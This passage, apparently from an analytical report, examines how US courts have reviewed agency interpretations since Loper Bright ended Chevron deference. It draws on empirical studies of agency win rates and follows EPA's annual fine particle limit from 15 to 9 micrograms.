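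The definition of "harm" that the wildlife agencies withdrew in 2026 could test this. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld that definition, partly by deferring to the Interior Department. If Nachmany is right, a future administration that restored the definition would have to persuade judges that it is the best reading of the statute, whereas under Chevron a reasonable reading would have been enough.

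A regulation does not get this protection just because an agency issued it while Chevron was in force. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit appeals court refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on the fees merchants pay when customers swipe a card, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reported.

### When the best reading is that the agency decides

Agencies keep the discretion that statutes give them. Roberts explained that a judge looking for the best reading of a statute may find that the agency is "authorized to exercise a degree of discretion". He added that Congress has often passed such laws, and he described three kinds.

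In the first kind of delegation, Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term. For example, companies must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress left it to the Commission to define that phrase by regulation. The Court's other example, about home-care workers, has already led to a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision, which *Express Delegation After Loper Bright* discusses (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026).

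In the second kind, Congress lets an agency "fill up the details" of a program. The phrase comes from an 1825 case about federal court procedure, and Roberts gave no modern example that clearly fits. It is therefore quite uncertain whether general clauses grant discretion, such as the one that lets the Secretary of the Interior issue rules to carry out the purposes of the public lands law. If all such clauses do, agencies have kept much of the discretion they had under Chevron.

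The third kind is a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Roberts cited a provision requiring EPA to regulate hazardous pollution from power plants if the Administrator "finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary". He also cited a water pollution law under which EPA sets limits when, "in the judgment of" the Administrator, discharges would interfere with certain water quality standards.

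A judge who finds that a statute grants an agency discretion must still recognize the delegation if it is constitutional, fix its boundaries, and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined a "substantial safety hazard" as one likely to kill at least a thousand people, a judge would probably decide that the definition falls outside any sensible meaning of the words. If the Commission instead set the threshold at a certain dose of radiation, the judge would ask only whether it had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice.

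When a court fixes the boundaries of an agency's authority, the agency can lose even if the statutory word is very flexible. Roberts took his description of "appropriate" from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which EPA lost. The agency had decided that regulating power plants was appropriate without considering the cost, and the Court held that the word required at least some attention to cost. EPA could still decide how much weight to give cost.

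The Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) applies this approach to an express power to define a statutory term. Daniel Rutherford committed two armed robberies in 2003, and his two firearms convictions alone carried a minimum of 32 years. In 2018 Congress cut that minimum to 14 years, but not for people already sentenced. Rutherford asked for a shorter sentence under a provision that lets judges reduce sentences for "extraordinary and compelling reasons".

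Congress told the Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing policy, to describe the "extraordinary and compelling reasons" that can justify reducing a prisoner's sentence. In 2023 the Commission decided that these reasons could include an unusually long sentence that would be much shorter under current law, if the prisoner had served at least ten years. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this part of the policy was invalid as applied to changes in law that Congress had chosen not to make retroactive. Justice Barrett cited *Loper Bright* both for the Commission's power to "give meaning" to the phrase and for judges' duty to interpret the statute independently. In her view, it is not extraordinary for a new penalty to apply only to later cases, and Congress's decision to leave old sentences in place cannot be a compelling reason to shorten them.

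The justices read a very explicit grant narrowly. Congress had expressly ruled out only rehabilitation by itself as an extraordinary and compelling reason, and the justices found another exclusion. They had fairly good evidence for it, because Congress had considered the prisoners in Rutherford's position and excluded them. The Commission can still decide how ill, how old or how badly needed at home a prisoner must be. But an agency with the power to define a term evidently cannot assume that judges will accept its definition.

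### Does "appropriate" need "in the judgment of"?

Both statutes that Roberts cited for the flexible words also mention the official's own judgment or finding, and judges have to decide whether those extra words matter. In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case, the Sixth Circuit treated them as essential.

Miguel Angel Moctezuma-Reyes, a Mexican citizen who worked in Michigan, was facing deportation. The government could let him stay only if his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative who was a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. Two of his sons, aged 14 and 7, were U.S. citizens. The Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears such cases, had long required hardship substantially beyond what deportation normally causes a family.

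The panel refused to defer to the Board on the phrase's meaning. The majority reasoned that treating broad words alone as a grant of discretion would repeat what courts did under Chevron. In its view, Congress has to add something like "judgment", "opinion" or "finds". An earlier version of the provision had required hardship "in the opinion of the Attorney General", but Congress had removed those words. The judges then interpreted the phrase themselves, reached nearly the same test as the Board, and denied the petition.

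The Board kept some discretion. Once the judges had settled the statute's meaning, they deferred to the Board's application of the statute to this family, though they did not say how much. Even when an applicant meets the test, the statute provides only that the government "may" let the person stay.

The change in wording is a good reason to deny the Board discretion over this particular phrase, but the general rule is more doubtful. Roberts's main text gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave flexibility, and did not add that Congress must also mention anyone's judgment. The Sixth Circuit expects such grants to be "rare", but Roberts wrote that Congress had often made them. The law review commentary *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2025), which shares the case's name, calls frameworks of this kind unworkable.

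Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, much would depend on small differences in wording. The Secretary of the Interior would keep discretion over threatened species, because Congress asked for the regulations "he deems necessary and advisable". But judges would decide for themselves how much quiet amounts to "substantial restoration" under the Grand Canyon law, unless another part of that law mentioned an official's judgment. Law360's *6th Circ. Ruling Paves Path Out Of Loper Bright 'Twilight Zone'* describes the ruling as essentially a clear-statement rule, under which judges will not find a grant of discretion unless Congress has made it explicit.

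The Third Circuit's *Schaffner v. Monsanto Corporation* (2024) is more favorable to the agency. The plaintiffs sued Monsanto under Pennsylvania law because its weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning. Federal law bars states from imposing their own labeling requirements on pesticides. EPA had approved the label without a warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use the approved label. The court agreed that judges must now decide what "misbranding" means in the federal statute. But it held that *Loper Bright* had not weakened EPA's authority to issue regulations carrying out the statute, so the federal rules barred the state claim.

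The two courts do not directly contradict each other, because one case concerned a flexible phrase and the other a general power to make regulations. But their assumptions differ greatly. The Sixth Circuit requires express words before it will find discretion, while the Third accepted the kind of rulemaking power many agencies have. The Roundup question later reached the Supreme Court in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. In an April 2026 brief, Monsanto (2026) complained that its opponent's position would let juries require further warnings unless Congress had expressly given EPA the power to bind the courts.

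The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the Utah railroad, *Seven County*, gives some support to the broader view of discretion. It states the general rule, which Mulvey and Pepson stress, that judges review an agency's interpretation of a statute "de novo", or from scratch. Yet the justices left the amount of detail in the environmental study largely to the Surface Transportation Board, although Congress had asked for a "detailed" statement without saying that the Board should judge how much detail was enough. The Sixth Circuit could answer that the justices considered this mostly a question of fact, but the case at least shows that an agency can have wide latitude even when the statute doesn't expressly leave the judgment to it.

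### Has delegation replaced ambiguity?

Scholars disagree about how much *Loper Bright* changed. Goodson thinks it took nothing from agencies that rely on broad statutory language, because their discretion never came from *Chevron*. A judge defers out of respect for the agency's opinion, but a judge who recognizes discretion must leave the decision to the agency because Congress assigned it there. The 1984 *Chevron* opinion already distinguished gaps that Congress had explicitly left to an agency from those it had left by implication. In Goodson's view, a court that once cited *Chevron* when it should have cited the agency's discretion would reach the same result today.

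Hickman and Wildermuth argue in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* that the end of Chevron changed what judges should examine, from the unclear word to the provision that gives the agency its power. They distinguish specific grants, such as an instruction to define a term, from general or "housekeeping" powers to make whatever rules a statute needs, with hybrids in between. Under their approach, specific and hybrid grants would get the milder review. When a rule rests only on a general power, judges would decide the statute's meaning independently, perhaps with Skidmore respect for the agency's view.

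This proposal is clearer than the Sixth Circuit's search for particular words, and it explains why an agency should have more freedom over some terms than others. It would also undercut the reasoning in the Roundup case if EPA's regulations rested only on its general power. But it requires a lot of sorting, and the hybrids will be hard to classify.

Others doubt that much has changed apart from the vocabulary. Hickman and Wildermuth cite Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor who thinks the passage on discretion reframes Chevron rather than overruling it. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a group that favors stronger regulation, finds that review of delegated discretion works much like Chevron's second step, though in fewer cases. Mulvey objects, in a post for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, that the Center still assumes ambiguity triggers deference. He is right that an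 unclear word is no longer enough. But once a judge finds that a statute grants discretion, the agency wins if its choice is reasonable, as it did under Chevron's second step.

Judges also have a practical reason to find such grants. Before the decision, the law professor Thomas Merrill warned the Court in a brief that lower courts lack the "decisional capacity" to examine every interpretive question exhaustively. Deciding that Congress left something to the agency is quicker. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2024 that courts might find delegations more readily, which would limit how many cases agencies lose.

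The Court has not settled whether Congress can still delegate by implication. In the 1944 newsboys case, the justices inferred from the labor statute as a whole that Congress had left the question of who was an "employee" mainly to the National Labor Relations Board. Roberts let that decision stand but confined it to questions closely tied to the facts. Kagan replied that if he meant to let agencies keep all such questions, much of Chevron would survive.

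Justice Gorsuch raised the matter again in October 2026, when the Court heard *Beaird v. United States*. Kendrick Beaird faced a longer recommended sentence because the Sentencing Commission's commentary counted his 17-round magazine as "large capacity". Under a 1993 precedent, judges defer to that commentary. Gorsuch asked how anyone could defend treating silence as a delegation. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, most of the other justices who discussed *Loper Bright* doubted that it mattered much in this case, partly because the sentencing guidelines are only advisory.

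Appeals courts still differ in how much they defer to the labor board. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a Pittsburgh newspaper's complaint that the Third Circuit had been "highly deferential" to the board's view of its own statute. Six other appeals courts have stressed that judges must decide such questions for themselves.

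## Has the end of deference changed what courts let agencies do?

Agencies have probably lost somewhat more often in court since *Loper Bright*, though the best counts cover little more than the first year. Judges have blocked many new rules and upheld most agency decisions in individual cases. It is much harder to tell how much discretion agencies have lost, because an agency can keep winning in court by attempting less.

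### The first 91 cases

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, covers 91 decisions from the 14 months after the ruling. Goodwin and Holm counted a win for the agency whenever the judges accepted its reading of the statute, even if the rule failed for another reason. Agencies won 57 percent of the cases, but the rate depended heavily on how the court reached its decision.

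| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling settled the question | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

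(Goodwin and Holm print 19 percent for the unambiguous cases, but 4 of 19 is 21 percent.)

The best evidence so far that agencies keep the discretion Congress gives them comes from the 18 cases in which judges found that a statute left a decision to the agency. The judges nearly always accepted the agency's decision. But these were only a fifth of the cases, and agencies won just 36 of the other 73.

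We can't conclude that the finding of discretion caused the wins. A judge who thinks a rule is lawful may be more willing to find that Congress left the matter to the agency, and a judge who calls a text unambiguous has usually decided the case at the same time. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that key terms are ambiguous, because agencies do better in those cases. I doubt the label matters that much, because a judge who is sure the text rules out the agency's reading is unlikely to change the result after agreeing to call the text ambiguous.

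Ryan Mulvey argues in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that ambiguity no longer matters. If he is right, the unambiguous cases should be grouped with the others in which judges interpreted the statute for themselves. Agencies won 31 of those 68 cases, or 46 percent.

Goodwin and Holm compare their 57 percent with the results in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Barnett and Walker's study of 1,558 agency interpretations in appeals court cases that cited *Chevron* between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77 percent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* deference and 56 percent when they applied *Skidmore*. But the 91 recent cases were counted however the court reached its decision, so the fairer comparison is with agencies' 71 percent win rate across all of Barnett and Walker's cases, which makes the drop 14 points rather than 20. With only 91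 cases, chance alone could move the rate by about ten points in either direction.

Mulvey accepts that agencies are losing more often and thinks they should be, because Chevron deference encouraged them to exceed their authority. Goodwin has called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic". The win rate can't settle this disagreement, since someone would first have to decide which cases the agencies should have won.

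Lindsay Clayton, who helps run the Justice Department's tax litigation, told a conference in January 2026 that agency win rates had held steady at around 60 percent, according to Shaw (2026), in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*. This remark, from a lawyer for the side that defends the agencies, is less informative than a published count of cases. Whether the rate is steady also depends on the starting point, because 60 percent would be a clear fall from Barnett and Walker's 71 percent.

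### New rules and routine decisions

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) covers all 111 federal appeals court decisions that cited the ruling in the first six months after it, and the 121 district court decisions that discussed it seriously. Judges blocked new rules or sent them back in 31 of 37 direct challenges (84 percent), but they fully upheld agency orders, such as permits and penalties, in 54 of 76 cases (71 percent).

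The 84 percent figure overstates the change. Several decisions could concern the same rule, and Craig included temporary orders that halted a rule while the case continued. She also thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable without *Loper Bright*. In her view, one that extended the ban on sex discrimination in schools to gender identity was "going down in flames" regardless.

Still, the gap between rules and orders makes sense, because an order usually applies a statute as the agency always has, while a new rule is more likely to apply it in a new way. Judges treated the agency's basic authority as the issue in 18 decisions about new rules but in only five about orders. If that pattern lasts, agencies will have the most trouble applying old statutes to new problems, which the major questions doctrine also makes harder.

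In health law the effects have been modest so far. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* (Gluck, Rothermich and Bendicksen 2026) found more than 4,000 citations of *Loper Bright* in opinions and court filings, but only a few hundred came from litigation involving a federal health agency. Most of the courts in those cases mentioned the decision in passing or said it made no difference.

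One important exception concerned medical tests that a single laboratory designs and uses. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule to regulate these tests as medical devices, and a district judge struck it down in 2025. Gluck and colleagues think a court might well have upheld the rule under *Chevron*, given how broadly the statute defines a device. The Trump administration did not appeal. It also dropped an appeal over a Biden-era rule against gender discrimination in health programs. When the government abandons a rule this way, no appeals court decides the case, so the loss does not appear in a count of appeals decisions.

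### A century and a half of decisions

Far more decisions are available for studying earlier changes in deference. Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities* (2026), started with about 491,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875. These were too many for one person to read, so he used language models.

The first model picked out about 28,000 cases in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Four law students read hundreds of cases and recorded whether the court had accepted the agency's view. A second model summarized each opinion, and a third was trained on the students' answers to classify the summaries. The first step scored 0.92 and the classification of outcomes 0.84 on a measure that combines the share of the right cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are right, where 1 is perfect. The system made an error on the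 1941 case about the coal-burning railroad, producing a summary in which the Supreme Court both rejected and supported the agency's view.

Stiglitz compared three periods: before 1937, when courts in theory decided legal questions for themselves; 1937 to 1984, when they deferred some of the time; and the *Chevron* years. Agencies won about 60 percent of their cases in the appeals courts in all three periods. Their success rate in the Supreme Court fell from about 60 to 50 percent, even as the official rules became more deferential.

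Those averages could hide an effect, since judges, agencies and statutes all changed over the period. Stiglitz looked at windows of five to 40 years around each change in doctrine, and in some tests compared the same judges before and after it. He found no consistent effect. For *Chevron* in the appeals courts, nearly all his estimates were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five percentage points, roughly the difference an agency could expect from having its case heard in one regional appeals court rather than another.

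He argues that judges side with the agency most of the time under any rule because they are generalists with a few young clerks and too many cases. When they care about a case, they can find a way around deference, for instance by declaring the statute clear. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the draft of the *Chevron* opinion, which one historian of the case takes as relief at not having to work through the details himself.

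This seems to conflict with Barnett and Walker's finding that agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* deference than when they did not. But they looked only at cases that cited *Chevron*, and judges had some choice about when to cite and apply it. If judges tended to invoke deference when they already agreed with the agency, the gap would appear even if deference changed no judge's vote.

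Older evidence points the other way, but less clearly than it first appears to. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that appeals courts affirmed agencies in 61 percent of cases in 1975 and 81 percent in 1985, but the rate was already 76 percent in 1984, the year of the Chevron decision, and was 76 percent again in 1988.

Stiglitz's data end before *Loper Bright*, so they can't show its effect. If the arrival of *Chevron* deference made little difference, that is some reason to expect little from its end. But the justices who decided *Chevron* apparently didn't think they were changing much, whereas in 2024 the Court explicitly told judges to stop deferring.

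### Why a win rate can stay the same

Deference could matter a great deal and still barely move the win rate, and Stiglitz uses a simple model to explain how. An agency chooses how bold a reading to adopt, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the most aggressive. Each judge has a limit on the same scale and rejects any reading beyond it. The agency doesn't know which judge it will get, and a bolder reading is worth more to it, but only if it survives. If *x* is the boldness of the reading and the judges' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agency wins with probability 1 − *x*, and its expected gain is

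*x* × (1 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* is 0.5, so the agency picks a middling reading and wins half its cases.

Suppose deference makes every judge accept readings up to 0.2 beyond their own limit. The chance of winning becomes 1.2 − *x*, and the agency's best choice rises to 0.6. It wins 60 percent of its cases, though it would have won 70 percent at 0.5. If the courts then end deference, the readings it has already adopted at 0.6 win only 40 percent of the time. Once the agency returns to 0.5, it wins half its cases again.

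The 0.2 is invented, but the pattern affects how to read the early studies. Agencies had written most of the rules in Craig's sample while *Chevron* was still in force. If they were counting on deference, their losses in 2024 would exaggerate the lasting drop. But some agencies had expected the change. The FDA was already defending its laboratory-test rule as the best reading of the statute in May 2024, a month before *Loper Bright*.

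Under the model, a recovery in the win rate also would not mean that agencies had regained their discretion. They might be winning more because they had stopped trying bolder readings of their statutes.

Challengers adapt too. A company that would not have sued under *Chevron* may sue now, which changes the mix of cases. Stiglitz thinks this matters less for agencies than in private disputes, because most important rules end up in court anyway. He relies partly on a statement by President Reagan's EPA head that 80 percent of the agency's rules over ten years had led to litigation. But the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), a research group at New York University, examined all 1,870 major rules from 1996 through 2023 and found that most were never challenged.

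If so, a shift in which rules people challenge could outweigh the effect of deference. In one calculation for the 1937 change, Stiglitz assumes that 25 percent of potential cases never reached court before it and 40 percent never did afterward. On those assumptions, the true effect on agencies could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise. The Institute for Policy Integrity also found that win rates for major rules had generally been falling since the Clinton administration, so some of the drop since Barnett and Walker's study may not be due to *Loper Bright*.

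### How often agencies changed their reading

Critics of *Chevron* deference also complained that it let agencies reverse the meaning of a law whenever the presidency changed hands. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, checked how often this happened. They found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, upheld an agency's reading at *Chevron*'s second step. Each decision left the agency free to adopt a different reading later, but agencies did so in only three cases.

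One was the FCC's reversal on whether internet providers are subject to the rules for telephone companies. The others concerned which union bodies must file financial reports and how to judge whether a college program prepares students for "gainful employment".

Bressman and Stack counted only switches to a wholly inconsistent legal interpretation, so they did not count the changes in gray wolf protection. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit accepted the Fish and Wildlife Service's view that it may remove part of a listed species from the endangered list. The Service ended protection for nearly all wolves in the lower 48 states in 2020, then restored most of it in 2023 after a court order. Its interpretation of what the statute allowed stayed the same throughout, even though the policy was reversed.

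The definition is sensible for testing the complaint about *Chevron*, but the sample is narrower than the complaint. It leaves out other appeals courts, decisions in individual cases and rules that no court reviewed. Agencies also had little time to reverse the rules upheld near the end of the period. The three do not include the health department's rules on whether "sex" discrimination covers gender identity, which changed direction in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

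Even so, three cases out of 96 suggest that agencies seldom replaced one approved reading with another. *Loper Bright* took away their freedom to do so, which is probably a small loss for most rules. Agencies also lost the freedom to choose an uncertain reading in the first place, which they had used in all 96 cases.

### Winning without keeping the choice

An agency can now lose discretion even when it wins a case, because a court that agrees with its reading of a statute may declare that reading the single best one, which would bind the next administration. Gluck and colleagues expect races to the courthouse over controversial rules for this reason. Goodwin and Holm would count such a case as a win for the agency, even though it would reduce the agency's options.

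In the 18 cases where judges found a grant of discretion, by contrast, the agency can usually make a different choice later. These cases support the view that *Loper Bright* left this kind of discretion largely intact, but they are too few to show how often judges will recognize it. An 89 percent win rate also doesn't measure how wide the agency's choice was, because a judge who upholds a pollution limit of 10 units, for example, has not decided whether 5 or 50 would also have been lawful.

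## How far apart can two lawful decisions under the same words be?

The history of one air pollution limit illustrates how wide an agency's choice can be. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards for how much of each common pollutant the outdoor air may contain. EPA's head, the Administrator, must set the health standards at the level that is, "in the judgment of the Administrator", "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Under those words, which Congress wrote in 1970, EPA has limited fine particles to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air, then to 12, and since 2024 to 9.

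Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometers across, much thinner than a human hair, and people breathe them deep into their lungs. They come from wildfires, dust, farming, engines and industry.

### What "requisite" rules out

EPA first set a limit for fine particles in 1997. Businesses and several states challenged it in court, some arguing that EPA should have considered cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards, and also upheld this delegation as having an intelligible principle.

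Justice Scalia's reasoning was mostly textual. Congress told EPA to base the standards on scientific "criteria" about a pollutant's effects, and did not mention cost. It explicitly told EPA to consider cost in other parts of the Act, so the omission looked deliberate. Scalia also doubted that Congress would have hidden such an important power in a modest phrase like "adequate margin". States can consider cost later, when they decide which factories and vehicles have to pollute less.

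In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Court later required EPA to consider cost before regulating power plants. Scalia distinguished the air quality standards because Congress had expressly tied them to public health. An Administrator can therefore have wide discretion under both provisions and still have to give different reasons for decisions under each.

The Court read "requisite" to mean that a standard must be neither higher nor lower than necessary to protect health. An Administrator who thinks the air is making people ill can't use the expense of cleaning it as a reason to keep the existing limit. Nor can an Administrator tighten the limit to help the climate, because the standard has to be based on how the particles affect people's health.

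This would be a fairly strict instruction if scientists knew of a safe level. If nobody fell ill below 10 micrograms, for example, EPA could set the limit at 9, and the difference would be the margin of safety. But the Court described fine particles as a "nonthreshold" pollutant, harmful at any concentration above zero, and accepted that EPA therefore has to make "judgments of degree".

Because there is no safe level, any limit above zero leaves some risk, and the Administrator has to decide how much is acceptable without considering the cost of removing it. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed in a separate opinion that the Administrator could not consider cost, but added that the Act doesn't require EPA to eliminate every health risk, however slight, if that would ruin industry. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because an Administrator who stops short of ruining industry has surely considered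 cost, whatever the official explanation.

### From 15 to 9

EPA has made five decisions about the annual limit:

| Year | EPA's decision | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Set the limit at 15 | Appeals court upheld it in 2002, after *Whitman* |
| 2006 | Kept 15 | Appeals court sent it back in 2009 for better reasons |
| 2013 | Lowered it to 12 | Appeals court upheld it in 2014 |
| 2020 | Kept 12 | No ruling yet |
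| 2024 | Lowered it to 9 | Appeals court upheld it in 2026 |

In 2006 EPA kept the annual limit on fine particle pollution at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although most of its science advisers wanted 13 or 14. A federal appeals court found that EPA had not properly explained why 15 would protect children and other vulnerable people. But the court left the limit in force while EPA reconsidered, and EPA did not lower it until 2013.

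The 2020 and 2024 decisions make the best comparison because two Administrators, only a few years apart, chose different numbers and explained them in detail. Both had to consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. An Administrator may reject the panel's advice but must explain any important departure from it. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), which upheld the 2024 limit, describes each Administrator's reasoning.

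In 2020 some of the advisers thought the link between fine particles and early death was still too uncertain to justify changing the limit, while others pointed to studies that had found harm in places where the air already met it. The Administrator in President Trump's first term sided with the first group. Each study reported the average pollution in the places it covered, and the average of those averages was 13.5 micrograms. He kept the limit at 12 because it was already below that figure.

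By 2024 there were new studies, and most of the panel's members had changed. The advisers now all agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. One member who had supported 12 in the earlier review now considered it inadequate. President Biden's Administrator took the lowest average in any of the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it.

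These two methods can give different limits even with identical evidence. Suppose three studies find harm in places where the air averages 10, 14 and 18 micrograms. An Administrator who compares the limit with the average of the three, 14, could consider 12 cautious. One who wants a limit below the lowest of the three must set it below 10. Both could have read the studies correctly, but the first wants more evidence of harm at low concentrations before acting on it.

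The whole difference between 12 and 9 shouldn't be attributed to discretion, though. The study with the 9.3 average was among the newer ones, and some of the other new studies had better statistical methods. With that research, the Administrator in 2020 might have chosen a lower number, or he might have kept 12 because he distrusted putting too much weight on this kind of study.

### What the data left open

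A fairer measure of discretion is the range of limits that experts would accept on the same evidence. In 2024 that range was 8 to 11. Every adviser rejected 12 because of the studies, so the data narrowed the choice, but the advisers weighed those studies differently and recommended different limits.

Industry groups argued that EPA's own evidence supported a limit of 10. EPA had found that a limit set 15 to 18 percent above a study's average would still generally keep exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For the study that averaged 9.3, that would be a limit of about 10.7 to 11. The Administrator answered that he also wanted to protect people living where the air is dirtiest.

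That was a choice about whom to protect. Better measurements could show how many people live in the most polluted places and how ill they get, but could not settle whether the limit should protect those people or only the typical resident. The judges held that the Administrator could give weight to the most exposed people. They also wrote that a limit of 9 was not "the only permissible judgment on this record".

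A limit of 10 would very probably have survived too, with a decent explanation, and I would guess the same of 8. Keeping 12 would have been much harder to defend after unanimous advice against it. The court has never decided whether 12 was lawful even in 2020. The challenge to that decision has been on hold for more than five years because EPA kept asking the court to wait.

EPA projected that by 2032 a limit of 9 instead of 12 could prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays, with net benefits of up to $46 billion (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win*). These are upper estimates from an agency defending its own rule, but even half as many deaths would be a large consequence of one official's judgment.

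Some of the three micrograms account for more deaths than others. In the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the Kentucky Attorney General asks the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling and reports that the national average fell from 13.5 micrograms to 7.6 in the first two decades of this century. Few places are still above 11, so a limit of 11 would change little, while each further reduction reaches more places and more people. A limit of 8 should therefore prevent more deaths than 9, and cost more. Estimates like these don't determine where the Administrator should stop, because without a safe threshold the number of deaths prevented keeps rising as the limit falls.

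The Attorney General replies that the evidence of harm becomes less certain at lower levels just as the cost of meeting the limit rises. EPA may consider that uncertainty but not the cost. States also complain that they can do little about wildfires and other fires on open land, which EPA found in 2022 caused 44 percent of fine particles. Under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, EPA also can't consider whether a limit is attainable when setting it, though it can relax enforcement for a state that is unable to comply.

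### The attempt to bring back 12

After President Trump returned to office, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case while the agency reviewed the 2024 limit. In 2025 EPA told the judges it expected to propose a new rule that fall and finish by February 2026. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to strike down the limit, calling any future rulemaking "irrelevant". The law firm Mitchell Williams quotes the motion, in which EPA "confesses error" and says it tightened the limit without the "rigorous stepwise process that Congress requires".

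EPA's main argument was about timing. The Act requires a "thorough review" of every standard at least every five years, and the next sentence lets the Administrator revise standards "earlier or more frequently". EPA had lowered the limit early, after a narrower review that focused on the most relevant new studies. It now said this was illegal, and that it should also have considered cost before deciding to revise early.

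On June 26, 2026, all three judges disagreed. The word "thorough" appears only in the sentence about five-year reviews, and they thought requiring a full review every time would stop EPA from responding quickly to new science. They rejected the argument about cost because considering cost earlier would have the same forbidden effect on the standard.

The ruling illustrates how judicial review has worked since *Loper Bright*. The judges decided for themselves whether EPA could revise the limit early, giving no special weight to EPA's new position that it could not. They deferred heavily on the number itself, because Congress had left that decision to the "judgment" of the Administrator.

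Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the case as one of several in which the Trump administration has tried to get rid of a rule without following the proper procedure. If the judges had agreed, the standard would have returned to 12 micrograms per cubic meter without EPA taking public comments or explaining why that level protects health.

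EPA may still try to raise the limit the ordinary way, and its loss gave it a quicker route. A lawyer at Bracewell pointed out that the agency now knows it can revise a standard early without a thorough review. EPA would still have to justify the new number on health grounds and answer the advisers who unanimously rejected 12.

For now the limit is 9, as Jones confirmed in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* on November 17, 2026. A limit does little until EPA decides which areas violate it, because those areas must then produce plans for cleaner air. EPA missed its deadline for those decisions. In July a federal judge in California ordered it to finish by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

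Industry groups asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to review the D.C. Circuit's decision, as Chemnick (2026) reports in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. Kentucky and 24 other states have done the same. The Court does not appear to have acted on either request.

### Reasons for a change of course

The general rules on reversing a policy come from two Supreme Court cases. The first, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a 1977 Transportation Department order that carmakers install either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under President Reagan, the department dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach, and it was no longer sure the rule would save many lives.

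The Court held that repealing a rule needs the same kind of justification as making one. The department had not discussed requiring airbags, which it could have done even if the belts were useless. Under the test from this case, a decision is arbitrary if an agency relies on a factor Congress did not allow, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be a difference of opinion.

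Four justices added that a new administration may reasonably take a different view of a rule's costs and benefits after an election. They still agreed that the department should have considered airbags. The department brought back a modified version of the requirement in 1984.

The second case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), made policy changes easier to defend. The FCC had long tolerated a single swear word on television, then started to treat it as indecent. The Court upheld the change. It required the agency to acknowledge that it was changing its policy and to give good reasons for the new one, but not to prove that the new policy was better than the old. An agency must explain more if the change depends on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

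An agency can fail even this fairly easy test. In 2011 the Labor Department decided that some car dealership employees were entitled to overtime pay, after decades of treating them as exempt. It gave almost no explanation, even though dealers had built their pay arrangements around the exemption. The Supreme Court therefore refused to defer to the new rule in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016).

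EPA's 2024 decision had none of these defects. The Administrator acknowledged that he was departing from his predecessor's analysis, cited the new studies and the advisers' unanimous view, and explained why he weighed the older evidence differently. An Administrator who wanted a limit of 10 or 11 could write a similar explanation. The requirement to give reasons mostly slows reversals and exposes the badly argued ones, leaving a well-prepared agency with nearly as many options as before.

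### The endangerment finding

EPA's reversal on greenhouse gases looks like an even wider use of discretion. Another part of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's "judgment", contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases meet this description, which obliged it to regulate them. It rescinded that finding in February 2026.

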